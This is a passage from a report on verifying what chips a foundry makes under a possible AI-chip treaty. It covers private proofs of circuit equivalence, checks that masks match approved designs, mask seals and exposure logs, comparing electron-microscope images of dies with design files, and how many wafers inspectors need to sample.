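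The owner can't show the inspector these steps, because they contain the secret circuit. Instead, the owner makes a cryptographic commitment to every clause, which hides the clause from the inspector and prevents the owner from changing it later. Both sides then run a protocol that checks that each committed clause follows from earlier ones.

Without further checks, the owner could cheat by sealing a circuit that contradicted itself, since a contradiction would then be easy to find. The protocol therefore also checks that the hidden part is consistent on its own and connects to the public part only through the shared inputs and outputs. Shen and colleagues designed the protocol to withstand cheating by either side. The inspector learns that the circuits are equivalent, how large the proof is, and roughly how many gates the hidden circuit has.

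They tested it on 37 small circuits. The table gives times for some of the slowest, along with two smaller multipliers for comparison.

| Hidden circuit | Clauses | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 53 seconds |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 7 minutes |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 69 minutes |
| Substitution table from the AES encryption standard | 700 | 83 minutes |
| 8-bit finite-field multiplier, used in cryptography | 538 | 166 minutes |

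An optimization made the proofs up to 2.88 times faster but revealed slightly more about their structure. Proofs for larger circuits ran out of memory or time. For two of the multipliers, even the faster version took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary check with the circuit visible.

Each extra bit made the multiplier proofs at least eight times slower. If that continued, proving a 16-bit multiplier, the basic unit of an AI accelerator, would take more than 100,000 years. This is a rough extrapolation. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing large circuits into small modules and proving each separately, but proving even one 16-bit multiplier is currently far from feasible, and an H100 has more than 250,000 multipliers.

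Two parties that each have a secret can also check a design together using a technique called garbling, which Hashemi and colleagues applied to design software. One party encrypts the table of possible results for each gate in a computation. The other receives keys that open only one row of each table, so it can complete the computation without learning what the intermediate values mean. Their system could protect a foundry's process kit as well as a vendor's circuit, but they tested it only by simulating circuits, and simulation can't cover every possible input.

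*BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) uses garbling to answer formal questions about hidden designs. A buyer can check whether a vendor's circuit has some property without seeing the circuit or revealing the question. The system verified 12 of 13 designs. The largest by number of variables was a memory controller with 1,786 lines of code. For that design, the question was whether writing a certain value to the controller would wrongly put a flash memory chip to sleep.

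Answering that privately took about 3.2 million seconds (37 days), about 84,000 times longer than the 38 seconds an open check took. After Liu and colleagues removed the parts of the controller that couldn't affect the answer, the private check took 294 seconds, but the vendor had to know which signal the buyer was asking about to remove them.

That shortcut would do little for design review. It works when a question concerns one small part of a chip, but whether a chip has 50,000 multipliers depends on the whole layout. Liu and colleagues also found that it helps less with circuits that mainly process data, as an accelerator does. Their system also relies on both sides following the protocol. A party could get a false answer by feeding in a false design, so the system would be unsuitable for a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat.

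Neither system checks what a reviewer would want to know. Shen and colleagues compare a circuit with a public specification, but Apple is unlikely to publish a complete specification of its next phone processor. Proving that a chip does not contain something is also harder than proving that it does. The owner could prove that the chip contains a multiplier by pointing to its sealed gates, but would have to account for every other gate to prove that there were no other multipliers.

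A proof based on counting would probably be more practical, because the computation needed to add up sealed items grows roughly in proportion to their number, while proofs of equivalence can grow exponentially. In the test on the AES table, checking the hidden clauses one by one took about 15 seconds, while searching for a contradiction took 4,661 seconds. An owner might use a counting proof to show that a layout has too few memory data lines for a leading accelerator.

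Multipliers would still need a different method. Vendors of ordinary blocks, such as processor cores and video decoders, could publish sealed versions with a signed statement that each had few multipliers. A designer could then prove that most of a chip consisted of copies of those blocks, and that the remainder was too small to hold 50,000 multipliers. This would work best for chips with a lot of licensed circuitry. A company such as Apple, which designs many of its own blocks, would need somebody to inspect those blocks and sign the statements.

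Shen and colleagues start with a netlist, which is a list of gates, but a foundry receives a layout made up of billions of shapes. A complete proof would also have to show that the sealed gates came from those shapes under the foundry's confidential rules. If that worked, the owner could make the same commitment cover the file that the foundry uses for its masks. Otherwise, a designer could prove that one chip was harmless and have the foundry make a different one.

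## Whether the masks and wafers match the approved design

Suppose inspectors have approved the design file of a phone processor. The foundry could still load the masks of another chip, so the inspectors also need a way to check that the wafers match the approved file.

Mask substitution (making wafers with masks other than those of the reviewed design) is mainly a problem for treaties. A foundry with customers around the world would risk its business by doing it. A customer who wants an undeclared accelerator can misdescribe the chip instead, as the House committee says Sophgo did. But a government that controls its own foundry could have it submit one design for approval and print another.

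### Why new masks are routine

Inspectors can't treat every new mask as a warning sign. Customers revise their designs, and each revision needs new masks. A product that sells well also needs duplicates, so that several exposure machines can print the same layer at once. Technicians repair defective masks and replace worn ones.

EUV masks wear out faster than older types of mask, which is why Ezequiel Russell of the memory company Micron calls them a recurring cost in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*. Chen explains in *Mask Contamination* that particles reach EUV masks at unpredictable times, and that one particle in the wrong place can print a defect on thousands of wafers in a day. Cleaning removes the particles but gradually wears out the mask.

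Foundries also keep many masks. Ten mask makers reported producing about 559,000 in the year to June 2020. If TSMC's 12,000 products needed an average of 40 masks each, the company would have 480,000, not counting duplicates. The masks are all about six inches square, so an accelerator's mask looks much like a phone processor's to anyone who doesn't examine the pattern.

A treaty that tracked AI chips without banning them would let a foundry keep working sets of accelerator masks. The foundry could run extra wafers with those masks and record them as phone processors.

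### What a substitution would take

An exposure machine can change masks in less than a minute, so a foundry that already has an accelerator's mask set can substitute it fairly easily and mostly has to falsify records. If the foundry has no such set, someone has to design an accelerator for its process, then pay for, make and store the masks without attracting attention.

In the same Semiconductor Engineering discussion, the lithographer Harry Levinson repeats an estimate that the mask set for a highly complex logic chip costs $10 million to $20 million. Designing such a chip might cost hundreds of millions. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* gives an older and higher estimate of more than $10 million at 7 nanometers and nearly $40 million at 3 nanometers.

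These sums would deter a small violation more than a large one. If a mask set costs $20 million and the foundry uses it to make 10,000 large accelerators (about 170 wafers), the masks add nearly $120,000 to the cost of each wafer, or $2,000 per chip. Over the roughly 50,000 wafers in Sophgo's orders, they would add $400 per wafer. A government that had already developed an accelerator for the same process would also avoid most of the design cost.

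A second set also takes time to make. By NVIDIA's figure, correcting the shapes takes about 30 million processor hours, or 12 days on 100,000 processor cores. In 2020, mask-writing machines with multiple electron beams took an average of 12 hours per mask, so one machine would need 45 days to write 90 masks. Not every mask needs such a machine, and a mask shop can use several at once. EUV masks take the longest to deliver, and in a 2022 survey reported by Semiconductor Digest, 70 percent of industry experts expected them still to take longer in 2024 than the most advanced masks for older exposure machines. A full leading-edge set probably takes several weeks, although the foundry can start wafers once it has the masks for the first layers.

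Few organizations can make such a set. Market Publishers lists Photronics, Toppan, DNP and Hoya among the main photomask producers, but not all producers make the most advanced masks. Christopher Progler of Photronics notes in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion that many chipmakers that use EUV have their own mask shops. Of the industry experts surveyed, 95 percent agreed that EUV masks require multi-beam writers, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Luminaries like high NA EUV and curvilinear photomasks*. The established makers of these machines are IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. Baker and colleagues mention NuFlare mask writers with 260,000 beams each.

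The supply of multi-beam writers is growing, however. In a 2025 survey reported in Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*, 88 percent of respondents expected purchases to increase over the next three years. Inspectors would need a current list of who owns the machines.

A secret mask set would also involve many people, including those who prepare the data, write and inspect the masks, tune the process and test the first chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how to enforce limits on AI research, concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. The same is probably true of a secret mask set, at least in countries where employees can safely report one.

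### Comparing the masks with the approved file

A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single shape in the design changes the whole fingerprint, and if the method is sound, constructing a different file with the same fingerprint is impractical. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of the approved file and leave the file at the foundry. If they needed the file again months later, they could recompute the fingerprint to check whether the foundry had altered it.

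Inspectors can't use this fingerprint to check a mask, though, because a mask is a physical plate. Even the data used to write the mask have a different fingerprint from the approved file, because the foundry has by then merged in licensed blocks, added dummy shapes, split dense layers across several masks and distorted the patterns to compensate for the optics.

To get an exact match, inspectors would have to repeat all these steps with the foundry's own software, settings and process data. Baker and colleagues warn that re-running the software that turns circuit code into a layout is expensive and may not give the same result twice. Optical correction could have the same problem.

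Working backward from the mask data would be more practical. Inspectors could simulate the image that the masks would print and check that it matched the approved layout within the process's normal tolerances. If the correction software simulates the image 20 times as it adjusts the shapes, simulating it once would take about 1.5 million core hours. To check whether the masks were for a different product, inspectors could simulate 1 percent of the die, which would take 1,000 cores about 15 hours.

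The simulation would have to account for the thin bars on the mask that don't print. Aki Fujimura, head of the software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some people expect next-generation EUV machines to need bars as small as 15 nanometers on the mask.

Inspectors would rely on the foundry's model of its optics, which the foundry could falsify. But the false model would have to make an accelerator's masks appear to print a completely different chip. Inspectors could test the model by comparing its predictions with a wafer they had examined themselves.

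After the mask data passed review, inspectors could record a separate fingerprint for each mask. The foundry could then write replacement masks from the same data, and would need a new review only when it revised the design or recalibrated its optical correction.

The foundry could also commit to the mask data without showing all of it to inspectors. It would divide the data into small squares, lock in a fingerprint for each, and then reveal a random selection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to choose the selection so that neither side controls it. If each item has a probability p of selection and k items are bad, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is:

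P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10 percent, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is above 99 percent if 50 items are bad but only 10 percent if one is. This method suits checking chip type, because an accelerator's data would differ from a phone processor's in nearly every square. Inspectors still have to recognize a bad item when they select it, and they have to treat any square that the foundry can't produce as a failure.

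Matching the data doesn't prove that the physical mask matches, but a mask shop's inspection machines could check the mask itself. KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* describes one that can compare a mask with its database or compare repeated dies on the same mask. Inspectors would need the database comparison, because dies on an unapproved mask would all match one another. They could test the machine by checking whether it detects known differences on a test mask.

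Foundries also inspect EUV masks repeatedly after delivery to look for contamination. KLA recommends combining these inspections with checks of the patterns printed on wafers. Inspectors could attend some of the inspections and save the results for comparison. But checking a mask proves only that it exists and has the right pattern, so a foundry could show inspectors the approved masks and then print with others.

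### Seals, logs and exposure records

The IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material. Wasil and colleagues call these seals the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. The agency verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

Seals would work best for accelerator masks that inspectors already know about. A foundry that made 30 kinds of accelerator die, with 90 masks for each and three copies of every mask, would have 8,100 masks, about a third of the number of IAEA seals. Inspectors could seal the boxes of any masks that weren't in use. If an agreement banned new accelerators, inspectors could keep every set sealed or watch the foundry destroy it.

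Seals would help less with masks in daily use, because those masks move constantly between storage, exposure machines, cleaning and inspection, and someone would have to break and replace the seal each time. Seals also can't reveal an undeclared mask set.

Foundries already track working masks closely, because a lost or dirty one can stop production. Brooks' *Reticle Management & Lithography* says the company's storage systems hold more than half of all masks and provide a record of each one. camLine's *reticle management silent guardian of semiconductor yield* advertises software that tracks masks throughout their lives and connects to storage systems, exposure machines and factory records. Such tracking is well established, and Haskins and Xia (2007), in *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history*, patented a database for it on behalf of the chip company AMD.

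These systems could show inspectors which masks printed each batch of wafers, but the foundry controls the records. A foundry hiding a second product would have to keep many false entries consistent. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry group, gives the example of a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needed 90 exposures, disguising 1 percent of the wafers would require 90,000 false exposure records a month, along with matching records for etching, cleaning and measurement. Software could generate these records, so inspectors would also need evidence from outside the foundry's database.

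For declared chip factories, Baker suggests instruments on chip-making machines to monitor production, checks on the materials the factory buys, and continuous monitoring at the exits. These methods detect undeclared production but don't identify a wafer's design. For that, inspectors could install readers that identify each mask as it enters an exposure machine. A reader that checked only labels would accept a mislabeled mask, so it would also have to photograph part of the pattern, and inspectors could occasionally send a mask for full inspection.

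Not every machine would need a reader, because a different product has different patterns in nearly every layer. On a process with 20 EUV layers, readers on the EUV machines alone would be enough. A factory making 100,000 wafers a month would need about 23 EUV machines, assuming each exposed 150 wafers an hour and ran 80 percent of the time. Factories that make 7-nanometer chips without EUV would need readers on more machines.

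Inspectors could also monitor the mask shops. Each shop could report a fingerprint for every mask it wrote, and inspectors could compare the list with the approved mask data. They could also compare the mask-writing machines' running hours with the declared output, since a hidden set of masks might take hundreds of hours to write. Shops would have to account for rejected masks too. These checks wouldn't delay customers' masks, but they wouldn't detect a set written at an undeclared shop, possibly in another country.

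### Comparing microscope images with the design

Wafers are better evidence than masks or records because they carry the pattern that the foundry printed. Scher and Thiergart propose tests for monitoring hardware on a small random sample of finished chips. These tests could also confirm a chip's type.

The best-known public test of this comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. It used four chips that Moos had designed and sent out for manufacture on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. The red team couldn't alter the finished chips, so it changed the design files. The blue team then looked for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what the red team had changed.

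Each file had ten changes. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed only filler. In the other six, the file showed the wrong type of cell. The 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the design file and cropped out the image of each cell. It then looked for logic where the file showed filler, and compared cells with the same label to find any that looked different.

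| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nanometers | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nanometers | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nanometers | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A single speck could cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected a clean room, a better microscope and improved software to help.

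In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the images with better software, which compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections between layers. Their method found all the planted changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same or nearly the same in these images but have different functions. This problem was worst at 28 nanometers. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, and designers can avoid using such cells in chips that need strong protection.

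Such pairs could hide a security flaw that involves only a few cells. But an accelerator's cells would differ from a phone processor's almost everywhere, so inspectors could miss many differences and still recognize the wrong chip.

On the 28-nanometer chip, a square 10 micrometers wide contained about 150 cells. The blue team's software raised a false alarm for about one cell in 4,000, so most squares on a genuine chip would show no differences. A square of logic from another product would probably show dozens. Inspectors would have to avoid on-chip memory, because foundries use the same memory cells in many products.

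A foundry might alter only part of an approved design, for example by replacing some of a phone processor's circuits with extra multipliers. Suppose 50,000 multipliers took up 5 percent of the die. If inspectors examined 59 random squares, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that differed:

1 − 0.95^59 = 0.95

At the blue team's speed, photographing these 59 squares would take about 13 minutes, not counting sample preparation and finding the right places. If a newer process took 20 times as long because its features were smaller, the imaging would take a little over four hours. But if the foundry had changed only one cell on a die of 110 square millimeters, the squares would have about a 0.005 percent chance of including it.

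Photographing a whole layer at the same speed would take one microscope about 170 days for the phone processor and about three and a half years for an H100-sized die. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up full scans, such as imaging each layer on a separate copy of the chip or using many electron beams at once, though the extra equipment would be expensive. Design review would need a full scan only if inspectors were also looking for small hidden changes.

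There is more uncertainty about newer processes because Puschner and colleagues tested nothing below 28 nanometers. But TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei's processors, which shows that commercial laboratories can already examine 7-nanometer chips well enough to identify a product. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also describes independent teardowns as a way to establish a chip's performance.

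Inspectors might not need a microscope to catch a careless substitution, because a wafer holds more than 500 phone processors but only about 60 of the largest accelerator dies. To avoid suspicion, a foundry would have to use accelerator dies with the same outline as the approved chip, and inspectors would then have to look at the dies' circuits.

The comparison raises the secrecy problem again, because the images show the customer's layout and the foundry's cells. The foundry could load the images and the approved file onto the computer behind the information barrier, and the computer would report only whether they matched. Inspectors would check the file's fingerprint first and keep control of the wafer until the comparison was finished.

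### How many wafers to sample

Suppose 1 percent of a factory's wafers carry another design. If inspectors choose one wafer at random, they have a 99 percent chance of missing the violation. If they choose 300, the chance that they miss it every time is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they have a 95 percent chance of catching it. More generally, the number of wafers they need is:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

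P is the chance of detection inspectors want, and f is the share of wafers with the wrong design. Baker's estimates for sampling AI chips use the same formula. The number of wafers to sample hardly depends on the size of the factory. At 100,000 wafers a month, 300 wafers is 0.3 percent of production, and destroying them all, at $10,000 each, would cost $3 million a month.

The formula assumes that every wafer has the same chance of selection. SEMI notes that factories move wafers in sealed pods of 25, and the wafers in a pod would normally carry the same design. If inspectors took 12 whole pods, they would have 300 wafers but only 12 independent chances to find the wrong design. Taking one wafer from each of 300 pods would be much better.

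The foundry could also hide wafers with the wrong design from inspectors, perhaps by moving them to another part of the site. If it hid nine out of every ten, only about 0.1 percent of the wafers inspectors could reach would have the wrong design. If the foundry chose the sample itself, it could leave those wafers out entirely.

| Choice of 300 wafers | Chance of catching a 1 percent violation |
|---|---|
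| Random, from all wafers | 95 percent |
| One from each of 300 random pods | 95 percent |
| All the wafers in 12 random pods | 11 percent |
| Random, but with nine in ten of the wrong wafers out of reach | 26 percent |
| Chosen by a foundry that is cheating | 0 |

Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching a continuing violation from 26 percent in one month to 97 percent over a year. But inspectors would need about four months on average to catch it, and the factory could make around 240,000 large accelerator dies in that time.

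The best protection is for the foundry to declare every wafer's design before it learns which ones inspectors will take. The IAEA uses a similar arrangement called a mailbox declaration, and Baker suggests adapting it to AI chips. The foundry would submit a permanent list of pods and their designs, and a random method that neither side controlled would pick from the list. Inspectors would treat a missing or broken wafer as a failed check unless the foundry could explain it. They would also have to look for unlisted wafers by counting pods and checking storage areas without warning.

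Chips take a long time to make, which gives inspectors several chances to find the wrong design. SEMI puts the average production time at four months, so a factory starting 100,000 wafers a month has about 400,000 in progress. A foundry couldn't easily fit a secret production run between monthly inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples midway through production. Inspectors could then photograph the transistors from above, before the wiring covered them, and could stop the wafers months before they became usable chips. They would also need to sample some finished wafers, in case the foundry changed the wiring afterward.

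Small violations are much harder to catch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many AI chips inspectors should sample to detect a forbidden training run, assuming that the cheater uses as few chips as possible. For a foundry, this could mean making 170 forbidden wafers, enough for 10,000 large accelerators, out of 100,000 wafers in a month. Inspectors would need to check about 1,760 wafers for a 95 percent chance of finding a forbidden one. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, even a single wafer could yield enough computing capacity to require monitoring. Inspectors would have to examine 95,000 of the 100,000 wafers for the same chance of finding it, so enforcing a limit that strict would have to depend on controlling the masks and exposure machines.
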